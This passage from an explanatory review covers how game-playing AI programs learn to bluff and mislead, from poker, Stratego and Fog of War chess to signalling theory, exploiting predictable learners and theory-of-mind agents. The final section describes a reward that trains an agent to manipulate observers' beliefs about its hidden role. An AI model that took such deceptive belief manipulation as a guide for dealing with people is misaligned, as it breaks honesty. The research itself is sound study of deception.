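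Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, compared the two approaches directly. In Leduc Hold'em, each player gets one private card, the players bet, a shared card appears, and they bet again. A pair with the shared card beats any unpaired card. The usual deck has six cards, but this study used all 52. One agent used CFR. The other was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The agents trained against each other for 100,000 games and then played another 100,000, which the researchers searched for bluffs in two ways:

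- The threshold detector counted any raise with an unpaired card below a ten.
- The statistical detector compared the hand with those that had led to the same action in the same situation. It counted a raise if the hand was well below the average for that action and the raise had a better payoff than checking or calling.

With both detectors, a bluff succeeded if the opponent folded.

| | CFR agent | DQN agent |
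| --- | --- | --- |
| Bluffs attempted, either detector | More | Fewer |
| Success rate, threshold detector | 36% | 34% |
| Success rate, statistical detector | 37% | 39% |

A bluff that works just over a third of the time isn't necessarily bad. In Kuhn poker, bluffs succeed exactly a third of the time at equilibrium.

The study shows that both agents raised with weak hands without being instructed to. Its comparison of the two is less reliable. The threshold detector counts a raise with a nine before the shared card appears as a bluff, although a nine beats more than half of the cards the opponent could hold. Under this detector, CFR's bluffs peak at sevens to nines, so some are probably ordinary bets on the better hand. Začiragić and colleagues conclude that CFR preferred to bluff with middling cards and DQN with lower ones, but under the statistical detector both agents' bluffs peak at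 around fives and sixes. The study also reports total bluff attempts rather than rates per weak hand, so an agent that stayed in more hands would have had more chances to bluff.

The researchers suggest that CFR bluffed more because it is designed to approach equilibrium play, in which a player must bluff to stay unpredictable. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the researchers had changed CFR to train against an outside opponent and say the training was too short to guarantee equilibrium play.

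### DeepNash's bluffs in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board, and capturing the enemy Flag wins the game. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are and the lower-ranked piece leaves the board. The exception is the Spy, the weakest piece that can move, which captures the strongest, the 10, if it attacks first. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10<sup>33</sup> ways. Basic CFR stores totals for every information set. Researchers have managed this for games with up to 10<sup>14</sup> information sets, but Stratego has far too many for it to work.

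*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes in what a player can see and gives a probability for each move, and this set of probabilities is called a policy. DeepNash learned its policy entirely in self-play, with no human games to copy.

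Simple self-play tends to go round in circles when information is hidden. In matching pennies, a player who favours heads teaches the opponent to exploit heads, which teaches the player to favour tails, and so on. DeepNash's training method deals with this in three repeated steps:

1. Choose a reference policy, and charge each player for departing from it. An action that the player takes with probability π and the reference takes with probability π<sub>ref</sub> costs η log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>), where η sets the strength of the charge. The opponent receives whatever the player pays.
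2. Train under these altered rewards until play settles down, which the charge guarantees in simple games.
3. Make the settled policy the new reference, and start again.

In a matching pennies example, the first reference policy shows heads 99.9% of the time. Play settles with one player showing heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%, and further repetitions move both towards equilibrium. Because the policy itself converges, the program doesn't need to compute an average.

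Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs by DeepNash in games against people. In what they call a positive bluff, DeepNash chased an 8 with an unidentified Scout, a piece of rank 2, as though the Scout were the 10. The opponent brought up the Spy to capture the supposed 10 and lost the Spy. In a negative bluff, the unidentified piece was the 10. The opponent apparently took it for something weaker, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. In the third game, DeepNash moved a Scout up to the opponent's 10 as if the Scout were the Spy, and a few moves later DeepNash's 7 captured a 5.

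The first two are the Stratego versions of von Neumann's two motives for bluffing. A Scout that chases an 8 looks strong when it is weak. An 8 beats a Scout, so the chase makes sense only because the opponent cannot identify the Scout. Such chases also give opponents a reason to attack unidentified pieces, which lets a real 10 capture an 8.

These are selected positions, however, and Perolat and colleagues did not count how often DeepNash bluffed. They say they use words such as "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, as a human observer might. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 ranked games on the Gravon website, but its opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no particular reason to look for patterns in its bluffs.

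### Ataraxos

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which the program Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so any weakness he found would still be there in the next game. He was also paid extra for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

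Ataraxos uses one network to arrange its pieces at the start and a separate policy-value network to propose moves and predict the result of the game. A belief network, trained on the program's own games, estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, a search procedure uses the belief network to sample likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out each candidate move in the sampled positions, and shifts the policy towards the moves that did best. The program then picks its move at random from the adjusted policy.

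Training relies on regularisation, here a penalty that pulls the policy towards random play. The penalty and the size of the policy updates both start large and shrink together during training. The strong penalty stops self-play from cycling through the same strategies, and weakening it lets the policy become more precise. Sokota and colleagues found that if they weakened it too quickly, the policy lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

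Training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million.

Players who faced Ataraxos said that its movements gave away less about its pieces than a person's would. They also said that it used some bluffs more sparingly than people do, and others that people consider far too risky. Nobody counted the bluffs, but these impressions suggest that Ataraxos did not simply rediscover human habits.

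The program's results in Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side, show that it could play a game full of bluffs at the highest level without explicitly estimating the opponent's pieces. According to Sokota and colleagues, Barrage requires more bluffing and more sandbagging, or pretending to be weak. Before the belief network was ready, the policy network played 50-game series without any search against three of the world's top four players. It won 29–17, 36–12 and 26–21, and the other games were drawn. The full version later beat Niemeijer, the top-ranked player and the one who had come closest to winning, by 31–14 with five draws.

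Sokota and colleagues also applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Ataraxos averaged between 24.41 and 24.86 out of a possible 25, depending on the number of players, and set a new record for every group size from two to five. All players share one score, so nobody gains by misleading a teammate. The same training method thus produces bluffs in one game and very effective cooperation in another, where the payoffs are different.

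### Fog of War chess and Generals.io

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the opponent's king. Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4. Obscuro chooses each move by search, without a policy learned in self-play. It builds a tree of possible continuations, evaluates the positions where the tree ends with an ordinary chess engine, and uses a fast version of CFR to find an approximate equilibrium in the tree.

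Zhang and Sandholm write that "Obscuro bluffs" and give an example. White's bishop captured a piece on a square that White knew Black was defending. Nothing protected the bishop, but Black didn't know where White's queen was. If the queen had been protecting the bishop, Black would have lost a queen by recapturing.

Some earlier programs for chess variants in which players can't see the whole board assumed that the opponent could see all of it. Such a program has no reason to bluff, because it chooses moves as if the opponent can see, for example, that a bishop is undefended. Obscuro's search accounts for what the opponent may not know, which Zhang and Sandholm say makes bluffing possible. The search looks for moves that would be good against any opponent, not just the particular person it is playing, and some of those moves are bluffs.

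Generals.io is an online war game in which players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base, with most of the map hidden. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent by having it play against the current version of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

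Straka and colleagues say that deception emerges naturally from the game's rules, since an attack on one side can hide the real one elsewhere. They did not measure whether their agent made such feints, so this case supports only a conclusion about the game.

Straka and colleagues looked inside the network at its attention heads, components that control which parts of the input the network draws on. One head tended to focus on the place where the enemy base was hidden, though nobody had trained it to do this. After the two sides had met but before the base was visible, the head's attention peaked on the correct block of nine squares 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The researchers point out that this does not show whether the agent uses the information when choosing its moves.

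### What "the program bluffed" can mean

None of these programs had a goal that mentioned deception, although other researchers have built agents with such a goal. CFR scores outcomes in chips, and the programs that learned by self-play received rewards for winning. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent arguably also had an incentive to be unpredictable, which is part of bluffing, since their training favoured some randomness. But CFR has no such incentive, and in the Kuhn example it still raised the bluffing probability from zero. A reward for winning is therefore enough, provided that the game hides information and bluffing is advantageous. Hanabi shows that hidden information alone isn't enough, as does Kuhn poker with large bets, which has an equilibrium without any bluffs.

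Hurwitz and Marwala describe two schools of thought about bluffing, one that considers it psychological and one that considers it a matter of playing the odds. The Kuhn calculation supports the second as an account of how a program can learn to bluff, and it also shows why the program keeps bluffing as training continues. If the first player called with every Queen, betting the Jack would be worse than checking by 1/3 instead of better by 1/6, and the bluff would disappear. "The program bluffed" can therefore mean that its strategy includes the bet because opponents fold to it, not just that the program happened to make a large bet with a weak hand.

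A CFR program plays from a table that lists what the player can see, the available actions and some numbers. When the table gives a probability of 1/4 for betting the Jack, a random draw decides whether the program bluffs in a given hand. The program therefore bluffs without considering what its opponent believes or deciding to mislead them.

The answer is less certain for neural networks. Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash has no explicit model of its opponent, but they are describing its design, and the network may have learned one in training. The Generals.io agent was built without a component for locating the enemy base, yet one of its attention heads came to track the base. This isn't evidence that the agent represents other players' beliefs, because the head tracked a location. But it does mean that designers who leave out an opponent model can't assume the trained network has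 none.

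## When false signals and misleading play pay off

A poker bluff risks chips, and an equilibrium strategy that includes bluffs loses nothing if the opponent knows the strategy. Other misleading behaviour lacks one or both of these features. A seller who overstates a car's quality risks nothing merely by making the claim, and a pool shark's early bad shots work only while the opponent believes they show the shark's real skill. Whether such behaviour succeeds depends largely on how far the players' interests conflict and on what the other side believes.

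### Costly signals and cheap talk

In a signalling game, as Davis defines it, chance assigns the sender a type, such as strong or weak, with probabilities that both players know. Only the sender learns the type. The sender then sends a signal, and the receiver sees it and chooses an action. The war game between S and T was a signalling game in which a weak S gave up a point to look strong.

*Maynard Smith revisited* describes Zahavi's handicap principle from biology, which holds that a signal must be costly to be honest. In an experiment with blue jays, honesty persisted when signal costs were high and disappeared when they were low.

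Cheap talk is the special case in which sending a message does not reduce the sender's payoff, the receiver cannot check the message, and the sender is not bound by it. It can still be honest. For example, two friends who only want to end up in the same café have no reason to lie about where they are going. But every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the facts and the receiver ignores them.

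### How much a biased adviser can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) covers the cases between fully shared and fully opposed interests. Its main theorem holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021) had to correct the proof.

Suppose an adviser knows what share θ of a budget a project deserves, where every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A client hears the adviser's message and chooses a share y. The client loses (y − θ)², so the client wants y to equal θ. The adviser loses (y − θ − b)², where the bias b is 0.1, so the adviser wants the project to get 0.1 more than it deserves.

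The adviser will not stay completely honest. If the client took every report literally, an adviser who knew that θ was 0.5 would report 0.6, and if the client subtracted 0.1 from every report to correct for this, the adviser would report 0.7. Crawford and Sobel proved that at equilibrium the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals θ lies in.

With two intervals, the adviser says "low" if θ is below some dividing point s and "high" if it is above. The client responds with the middle of the interval, which is s/2 or (1 + s)/2. An adviser exactly at s must be indifferent between the two messages, so the adviser's preferred share, s + b, must lie halfway between the client's two responses:

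s + b = ½ [s/2 + (1 + s)/2], so s = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3, and the client chooses 0.15 or 0.65. A third message is impossible. The same condition must hold at every dividing point, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. Three intervals would therefore have lengths L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. Once b reaches 0.25, s falls to zero and only babbling remains. With a bias of 0.01, the adviser could use up to seven messages.

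| What the adviser conveys (bias 0.1) | Client's average loss | Adviser's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| "Low" or "high" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| The exact value | 0 | 0.010 |

Free messages can therefore carry some information between players who partly disagree, which the handicap principle does not allow for. The last row also shows that the adviser would do better on average if lying were impossible. The temptation to exaggerate leaves both players worse off, even though nobody is systematically fooled.

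### Lies that deceive nobody

Nearly forty years later, one of the two authors returned to the subject. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates three properties of a message:

- It is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes what the sender knows to be the case.
- It is deceptive if another available message would have brought the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth.
- It is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision.

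To define "closer to the truth", Sobel compares the receiver's beliefs after the message sent, m, with those after some alternative n. Message m is deceptive if

belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × ρ,

where p is less than 1, n leaves the true state some probability, and ρ is a belief that gives it none. In other words, m adds error to what the receiver would have believed after n.

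The three properties do not always occur together. A referee may overstate a candidate's abilities in a job reference, and every employer may make the right allowance for it. When θ is 0.35, the adviser above truthfully says that θ is above 0.3, and the client chooses 0.65, although 0.15 would have been closer to θ. Or suppose that half of a dealer's cars are good, and the dealer calls all of these and half of the bad ones good. A buyer who knows this puts the chance of a good car at two thirds after hearing "good", and buys.

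| Message | Lie | Deceptive | Damaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflated reference that employers discount correctly | Yes | No | No |
| "Above 0.3", when the true value is 0.35 | No | No | Yes |
| "Good", said of a bad car | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The adviser's message is not deceptive, because the only alternative, "low", would have led the client to rule out the true value. The dealer's message is deceptive even though the buyer's odds are correct, because the buyer would have known the truth for certain if the dealer had said "bad".

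Sobel's definition classes the equilibrium bluff as deceptive, which the definitions at the start left unsettled. In Kuhn poker, when the second player bets the Jack after a check, an opponent with the Queen puts the chance of a Jack at one in four. If the second player had also checked, the opponent would have been certain of the Jack. Ahmadi and colleagues do not count the bet as deceptive because they judge the whole strategy, whereas Sobel judges the action taken with a particular hand.

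Sobel also shows that a sender with a finite set of messages can always avoid deceiving, and that nobody can deceive a receiver whose beliefs do not respond to messages. But a client who avoided deception by ignoring the biased adviser would raise the average loss from 0.031 to 0.083.

### When some people take words at face value

In these equilibria, receivers know how often senders mislead, but many successful lies depend on receivers who don't know this. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models such lies using the Allied invasion of France in 1944, when the Allies feinted at Calais and landed in Normandy.

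An attacker announces one of two targets and then attacks either one, while the defender chooses which to defend. The table gives the attacker's gain, which is also the defender's loss. An unopposed attack at Calais is worth more because Calais was easier to reach.

| | Defend Normandy | Defend Calais |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack Calais | 1.4 | 0 |
| Attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

If both players are fully rational and know it, the announcement is useless, because the attacker would have a reason to change any pattern the defender could learn from. Both sides randomise, and the attacker gains 0.58 on average.

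Crawford adds players who follow simple rules. Some defenders believe the announcement, and others assume the opposite. Some attackers tell the truth and others lie, but both kinds attack Calais because they expect the defender to defend Normandy. The remaining players, whom Crawford calls Sophisticated, know what share of the population follows each rule and respond as well as they can.

Take shares that satisfy Crawford's conditions. Among defenders, 45% are believers, 15% assume the opposite and 40% are Sophisticated. Among attackers, 60% are liars, 20% tell the truth and 20% are Sophisticated. A Sophisticated attacker's best plan is then to announce Calais and attack Normandy:

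1. Believers hear "Calais" and defend Calais.
2. A Sophisticated defender who hears "Calais" knows that it comes either from a truth-teller, who will attack Calais, or from a Sophisticated attacker, who will attack Normandy. With these shares, the two are equally likely.
3. Leaving Calais open would cost 1.4 and leaving Normandy open would cost 1, so the Sophisticated defender also goes to Calais.
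4. The attacker therefore finds Normandy undefended 85% of the time and gains 0.85 on average.

Announcing Normandy and attacking Calais would fool only the believers and earn 0.45 × 1.4 = 0.63. Sophisticated defenders are not fooled in either case, but accept the smaller of two risks. On average, believers lose 1.04 and Sophisticated defenders lose 0.20.

The best lie depends on the audience. If believers still outnumber their opposites by three to one but make up more than 58% of defenders, the Sophisticated attacker should announce Normandy and attack Calais, the more valuable target, because enough defenders will now believe the lie to justify the attempt. If Sophisticated players are common on both sides, they randomise, and every type earns what it would have earned without any messages. Crawford suggests that successful types would spread until the population was near this point. Trusting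 players could then survive, because they would no longer do worse than anyone else.

The model explains why a defender might guard the wrong place without being naive. It is less reliable as history, because Crawford assumes the population shares. The Allied deception was also an elaborate operation rather than a free message, though Crawford argues that it cost little compared with the invasion. An earlier model by Hendricks and McAfee, which treats feints as real but imperfectly visible commitments of force, also produces successful feints. However, its two locations are interchangeable, so it gives no reason to feint at Calais in particular.

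### Players who disagree about the game

Crawford's model assumes that even believers know which game they are playing. A hypergame drops this assumption. It consists of several games, one for each player's view of the situation, and these views may differ about who is playing, what each player can do and what each player wants.

In an example from Davis, Anna and Ben each choose a cinema without consulting the other. Anna believes that two films are showing, A and B. She gets 2 points if they both see A and 1 point if they both see B. Ben's scores are the other way round, and neither gets anything if they go to different films. In the randomised equilibrium of this game, Anna chooses A two thirds of the time and expects to meet Ben four times out of nine. But Ben knows that a third film, C, is also showing, which he prefers to A and B whether or not Anna is there. He therefore goes to C,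 and Anna never meets him.

Anna assigns no probability to a third film, whereas in an ordinary game of incomplete information she would assign it some and allow for it. She cannot discover this mistake by reasoning carefully within her own game. Ben has not lied and may not have tried to mislead her, but a deceiver could exploit such a gap just by keeping the extra option hidden. Davis remarks that the best deceptions often leave the victim certain of something false.

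Researchers have mostly used hypergames to reconstruct past conflicts, including the fall of France in 1940 and the Suez crisis. On 11 and 12 January 1991, Wang and Hipel modelled the Gulf crisis and predicted air strikes on Iraq followed by a ground war. The air campaign began days later. The prediction was an undemanding test of the method, since the United Nations had already set a deadline of 15 January for Iraq to leave Kuwait.

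### Robots that evolved misleading signals

People invented all the deceptions above, but in an early experiment by Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri and colleagues, misleading signals arose without a designer. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes small colonies of robots that searched for food in an arena that also contained poison, which looked the same from a distance. The robots could send and see light signals. An evolutionary procedure repeatedly copied the more successful controllers with random changes, and the scoring did not reward communication itself.

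Robots readily evolved helpful signals when those in a colony were genetically similar and whole colonies competed. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved signals that misled others about food, and the colonies performed worse as a result. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* explains such differences through inclusive fitness, which counts both a robot's own survival and its ability to help its relatives. Relatedness brings the robots' interests closer together, much as a smaller bias does for the adviser and client.

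A false signal works only if other robots already respond to signals. In a later experiment by Mitri, Floreano and Laurent Keller, robots at first flashed at random, but they gathered around the food, so the brightest area showed where it was. Competing robots then evolved to flash less near food. They never stopped completely, because the benefit of hiding their light shrank as the light revealed less. None of these robots needed any idea of what another robot believed.

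### Building up an expectation in order to break it

When players meet repeatedly, their past actions can mislead even if they never exchange a message. Sobel recounts a two-round example by Ettinger and Jehiel. The table gives Row's gain, which is Column's loss.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 5 | 3 |
| Down | 0 | 7 |

Half of all Row players always choose Up. The others are rational, choosing Up in the first round and Down in the second. Column knows how often each type chooses Up overall but does not distinguish between the rounds, and so thinks that a rational Row chooses Up half the time in each round.

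After seeing Up, Column concludes that Row is the simple type with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, and expects Up again with probability 5/6. Right is the better reply whenever the probability of Up exceeds 7/9, so Column chooses Right. Row plays Down and gains 7, for a total of 12, compared with about 7.8 from two rounds of ordinary equilibrium play. Because both types begin with Up, the true probability that Row is the simple type is still one half. Had Column used that figure, it would have expected Up with probability only 3/4 and chosen Left.

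Ahmadi and colleagues extend the idea to any number of rounds. Their opponent reacts only to how often the player has used each action. The main example is a rule called empirical risk minimisation, or "follow the leader". Before each round, the opponent calculates what each of its actions would have earned in total against the player's past actions, and chooses the one with the highest total. This is sensible if the player draws every action at random from the same distribution, which is a much simpler belief than those used by programs with explicit models of other players.

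Let T be the number of rounds, and let V be the average payoff per round from the best mixed strategy that the player could announce, given that the opponent replies as well as possible. Then

deception bonus = (highest total payoff from any sequence of actions) − T × V.

One of their games amounts to matching pennies with an extra option. The opponent wins a point if the coins match, and the player wins a point if they differ. The opponent can also pass, which gives the player nothing and the opponent a reward δ small enough to total less than one point over the whole game. The opponent breaks ties by preferring heads to tails and tails to passing.

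No announced strategy earns the player anything. The opponent matches the more common side if the player favours it by more than a tiny margin, and passes if the player mixes heads and tails evenly. But suppose the player alternates, starting with tails.

| Round | Opponent's totals for heads, tails, pass | Opponent's choice | Player's choice | Player's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Heads | Tails | 1 |
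| 2 | −1, 1, δ | Tails | Heads | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2δ | Pass | Tails | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1, 3δ | Tails | Heads | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 4δ | Pass | Tails | 0 |
| 6 | −1, 1, 5δ | Tails | Heads | 1 |

From the third round on, the same two steps repeat. Whenever tails is ahead in the count, the opponent bets on tails and the player shows heads. Over an even number of rounds T, the player earns T/2 + 1 points, or about half a point per round, all from the deception bonus.

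The player shows heads exactly half the time, as a fair coin would on average, but tossing a coin would earn nothing. The player profits only because the actions alternate and the opponent ignores their order. An opponent who noticed the alternation, or was told about it, could win every remaining round.

The opponent would not need to notice the pattern. If it used regret matching, the rule behind CFR, it would in the long run do at least about as well as if it had passed every time, so the player's half point per round would gradually disappear. General-sum games offer less protection. Ahmadi and colleagues cite work by Deng and colleagues showing that, against certain learners of this kind, a player can do better than with the best announced strategy. Mansour and colleagues characterised the learning rules that prevent this extra gain.

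### How large the bonus is and how hard it is to find

The bonus has no upper limit if the payoffs have none. In another of the games, the player shows tails and then heads, which makes the opponent's totals equal and leads it to make a choice it would otherwise avoid. The player then collects an enormous one-time prize.

Other games have no bonus. Suppose one of the opponent's actions always earns it 1 and another always earns it 0, whatever the player does. The second could be worth 10 points to the player, but no history of play makes it attractive to the opponent, so the player can only choose the best response to the first.

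Making a sacrifice to influence the opponent does not guarantee a bonus either. Ahmadi and colleagues use one game to show that a player must plan ahead. In this game, a "bait" action never earns the player anything, but it makes the opponent choose an action against which the player's other action earns, say, 10 points. Alternating the two earns about 5 points per round, while always taking the best immediate payoff earns 1. But the player could earn almost as much as by alternating if it openly announced that it would use the bait just over half the time.

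The preparation can also take a long time. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game in which a player with only five actions needs 12,900 rounds to balance the opponent's totals before it can collect anything.

Finding the best misleading sequence is hard in general. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within a constant factor of the best payoff against follow-the-leader, even in zero-sum games. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. Each of the player's actions sets one variable to true or false, and the opponent makes the mistake that gives the player the large payoff only if the settings satisfy every condition in the puzzle. An efficient algorithm that always got within a constant factor of the best payoff could therefore solve such puzzles efficiently, which computer scientists believe is impossible.

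This is a worst-case result, and small games are easy to solve. With three actions and 25 rounds, there are about 847 billion possible sequences. But the opponent reacts only to how often each action has been played, so a program needs to store the best result for fewer than 3,300 combinations of counts. If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, another method guarantees at least half of the best possible payoff, provided that payoffs are never negative. It divides the game into blocks of m rounds, uses one block to fill the opponent's memory with a useful history, and exploits the opponent's response in the next.

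Ahmadi and colleagues estimated how much a player typically gains from deception by generating random games with payoffs between −1 and 1 and computing the bonus against follow-the-leader, averaged over 500 games for each setting. The bonus was consistently low in general-sum games and much larger in zero-sum games, where it also grew with the number of actions. In both kinds of game, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

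They conclude that deception tends to bring large gains in competition but little benefit where the players can also cooperate. This agrees with Wagner and Arkin's earlier proposal, described by Davis, that deception is worthwhile when the players' interests conflict and each player's result depends heavily on the other's actions. A likely reason is that in a general-sum game the player can often announce a strategy that suits both sides, which leaves less to gain from deception.

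The size of the bonus in zero-sum games reflects the opponent as much as the competition. Follow-the-leader always makes the same choice after the same counts, so a player who knows the rule can predict every move. Against a regret-matching opponent, the average bonus per round in these games would shrink towards zero.

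## Agents that model what other players believe about them

A player needs to know only how the opponent counts past actions to exploit follow-the-leader, the rule in Ahmadi and colleagues' games. In hidden-role games, where the teams are secret, opponents also consider why somebody acted as they did, so a player has to anticipate what they will conclude to mislead them deliberately.

### Orders of theory of mind

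Theory of mind is the ability to model what others believe, want and intend. Its order is the number of these models nested inside one another. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines order recursively. An agent of order 0 treats the other player as part of the environment. An agent of any higher order k assumes the other player has order k − 1, predicts that player's action accordingly, and chooses the best reply.

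In the earlier example, a werewolf voted to expel her own teammate Clara. We will call the werewolf Wanda and imagine that a villager named Victor is watching the vote.

- At order 0, Wanda thinks only about keeping werewolves in the game, so she votes to save Clara.
- At order 1, Wanda assumes that Victor has order 0 and will vote against whomever he already suspects. She still votes to save Clara if her vote could change the result.
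- At order 2, Wanda assumes that Victor has order 1. He expects a werewolf to save Clara, so a vote for Clara would give Wanda away. She votes to expel Clara.

Victor would need order-3 reasoning to see through this vote, and Wanda would need order-4 reasoning to anticipate that he would. Planned deception about one's own role begins at order 2, where a player first considers what others will infer about her.

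### What deeper models cost and gain

In principle, beliefs about beliefs can go on forever. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe how the game theorist John Harsanyi avoided this in the 1960s by assuming that chance assigns each player's private information with probabilities everyone knows. They consider this impractical for a program that must interact with unfamiliar players. Recursive models instead stop at a chosen depth. At the bottom level, the program assumes something simple about the other player, such as that all actions are equally likely. It works out the best reply to that behaviour, uses this reply as its prediction one level up, and continues until it reaches its own decision.

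*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the interactive POMDP. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes one agent that cannot see the state of the world directly and assigns a probability to each possible state. In the interactive version, the agent is also uncertain about the other agents' beliefs.

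In their example, two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door costs 100, and listening costs 1. An agent that listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose that neither agent knows anything at first, both listen, and the first hears a growl on the left. It is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. It doesn't know what the second agent heard, but it can calculate the probability that the second agent also favours the left:

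0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745.

The first agent needs this figure to predict whether the second will soon open a door, because opening one moves the tiger to a random place and makes everything the first has heard useless.

The computation required grows quickly with depth. If an agent considers M possible models of the other at each level, a depth of l requires solving on the order of M<sup>l</sup> ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that means ten problems at depth 1 and 1,000 at depth 3. Adding players also makes the task harder because the number of combinations of models grows exponentially with the number of agents, according to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015). By contrast, *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) covers settings in which everybody can see the full state, where computation grows only in proportion to depth. Much of the computation therefore seems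 to come from having to guess what others have seen, which is also what makes deception possible.

de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, measured what each level gains. Their simulated agents played four zero-sum games against opponents one order below them: rock-paper-scissors, two variants with five actions, and a bidding game with numbered tokens. Agents of orders 1 and 2 clearly beat their opponents. Agents of order 3 won by only a small margin. Order 4 brought almost no further advantage, and in rock-paper-scissors the faster learner usually won. One possible reason was that a game with three actions leaves room for only three different predictions, but the pattern was much the same with five.

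de Weerd and colleagues trace the small gain from order 3 to how their agents learn. Each agent starts with simple predictions and gains confidence in whichever order has been predicting its opponent correctly. Once an agent of order 3 plays in a way that its order-2 opponent can't model, all of the opponent's predictions fail. The opponent falls back to order 0 and works its way up again, and this constant switching makes it hard to predict. Randomising evenly is also a defence, and it needs no theory of mind.

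The benefit of deeper reasoning varies across games. In *Negotiating with other minds*, first-order theory of mind helped agents little, but second-order theory of mind helped them greatly because it let them reason about how to communicate their interests. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* studied an evolutionary game of deception and concluded that deception drives higher orders to emerge. Albrecht and Stone cite an analysis of a large collection of human play that estimated an average depth of 1.5.

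Deeper reasoning about a partner can harm cooperation. Mu and colleagues had pairs of agents built on language models choose repeatedly between two options, and each agent scored 5 points whenever the choices differed. When the agents could see each other's previous choice, pairs whose orders differed by one scored the maximum of 75. Two agents of order 1 scored nothing, because they kept making the same choice as each tried to differ from the other.

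### Rewarding an agent for misleading observers

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, turned second-order theory of mind into a reward, using a method they call Bayesian belief manipulation. They tested it in Rescue the General, a grid-based game they designed. The main version has four blue soldiers, one red and one green. The blue soldiers know where a general is, and it takes at least two of them to drag him to the edge of the map, which is their goal. Red has to find the general and shoot him. Green is a lumberjack who scores by harvesting trees and has no interest in the general. Red can see the team of any soldier in view, but the others can't. The players can't talk, so blue has to judge which team each soldier is on from the way they move and shoot.

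Suppose that a soldier takes action a while another watches. Let π<sub>z</sub>(a) be the probability that a soldier of role z would take this action in the same situation, and let P(z) be the observer's current probability that the soldier has role z. An observer who follows Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the true role by the factor

ρ = π<sub>true</sub>(a) ÷ the sum of π<sub>z</sub>(a) × P(z) over all roles z.

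The agent's bonus is −log ρ. It is positive when ρ is below 1, meaning the action misled the observer by making the true role seem less likely, and negative when ρ is above 1, meaning the action made the true role seem more likely.

For example, a blue soldier watches red take a step towards a tree. The blue soldier starts with probabilities of 0.2 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.6 for blue, based on the sizes of the teams. The chances of taking the step are invented.

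| Role | Observer's probability before | Chance that this role takes the step | Observer's probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red (true) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Green | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Blue | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The sum is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.2, so ρ = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. With natural logarithms, the bonus is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

The chances in the third column must describe the situation as the observer understands it. If red shoots east, where the general is standing, a blue soldier who knows that red can see the general will take the shot as a sign of red. If blue doesn't know that anyone is there, the shot may be no more typical of red than of the other roles, in which case ρ is 1 and red receives no penalty. The bonus is also zero if the observer is already certain that the soldier is red, so red gains nothing by trying to deceive that observer.

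Red therefore has to estimate what each observer thinks red has seen. Reconstructing everybody's observations would be laborious, so Aitchison and colleagues trained a second neural network to predict the other players' beliefs directly. For each player, it predicts how likely that player thinks the soldier is to be red, green or blue, and what that player would expect the soldier to do next in each role. The network was trained to match the other agents' actual predictions. It is used only to calculate the bonus, so the researchers could discard it after training. The finished red player doesn't need it, because training has already shaped red's policy to mislead observers.

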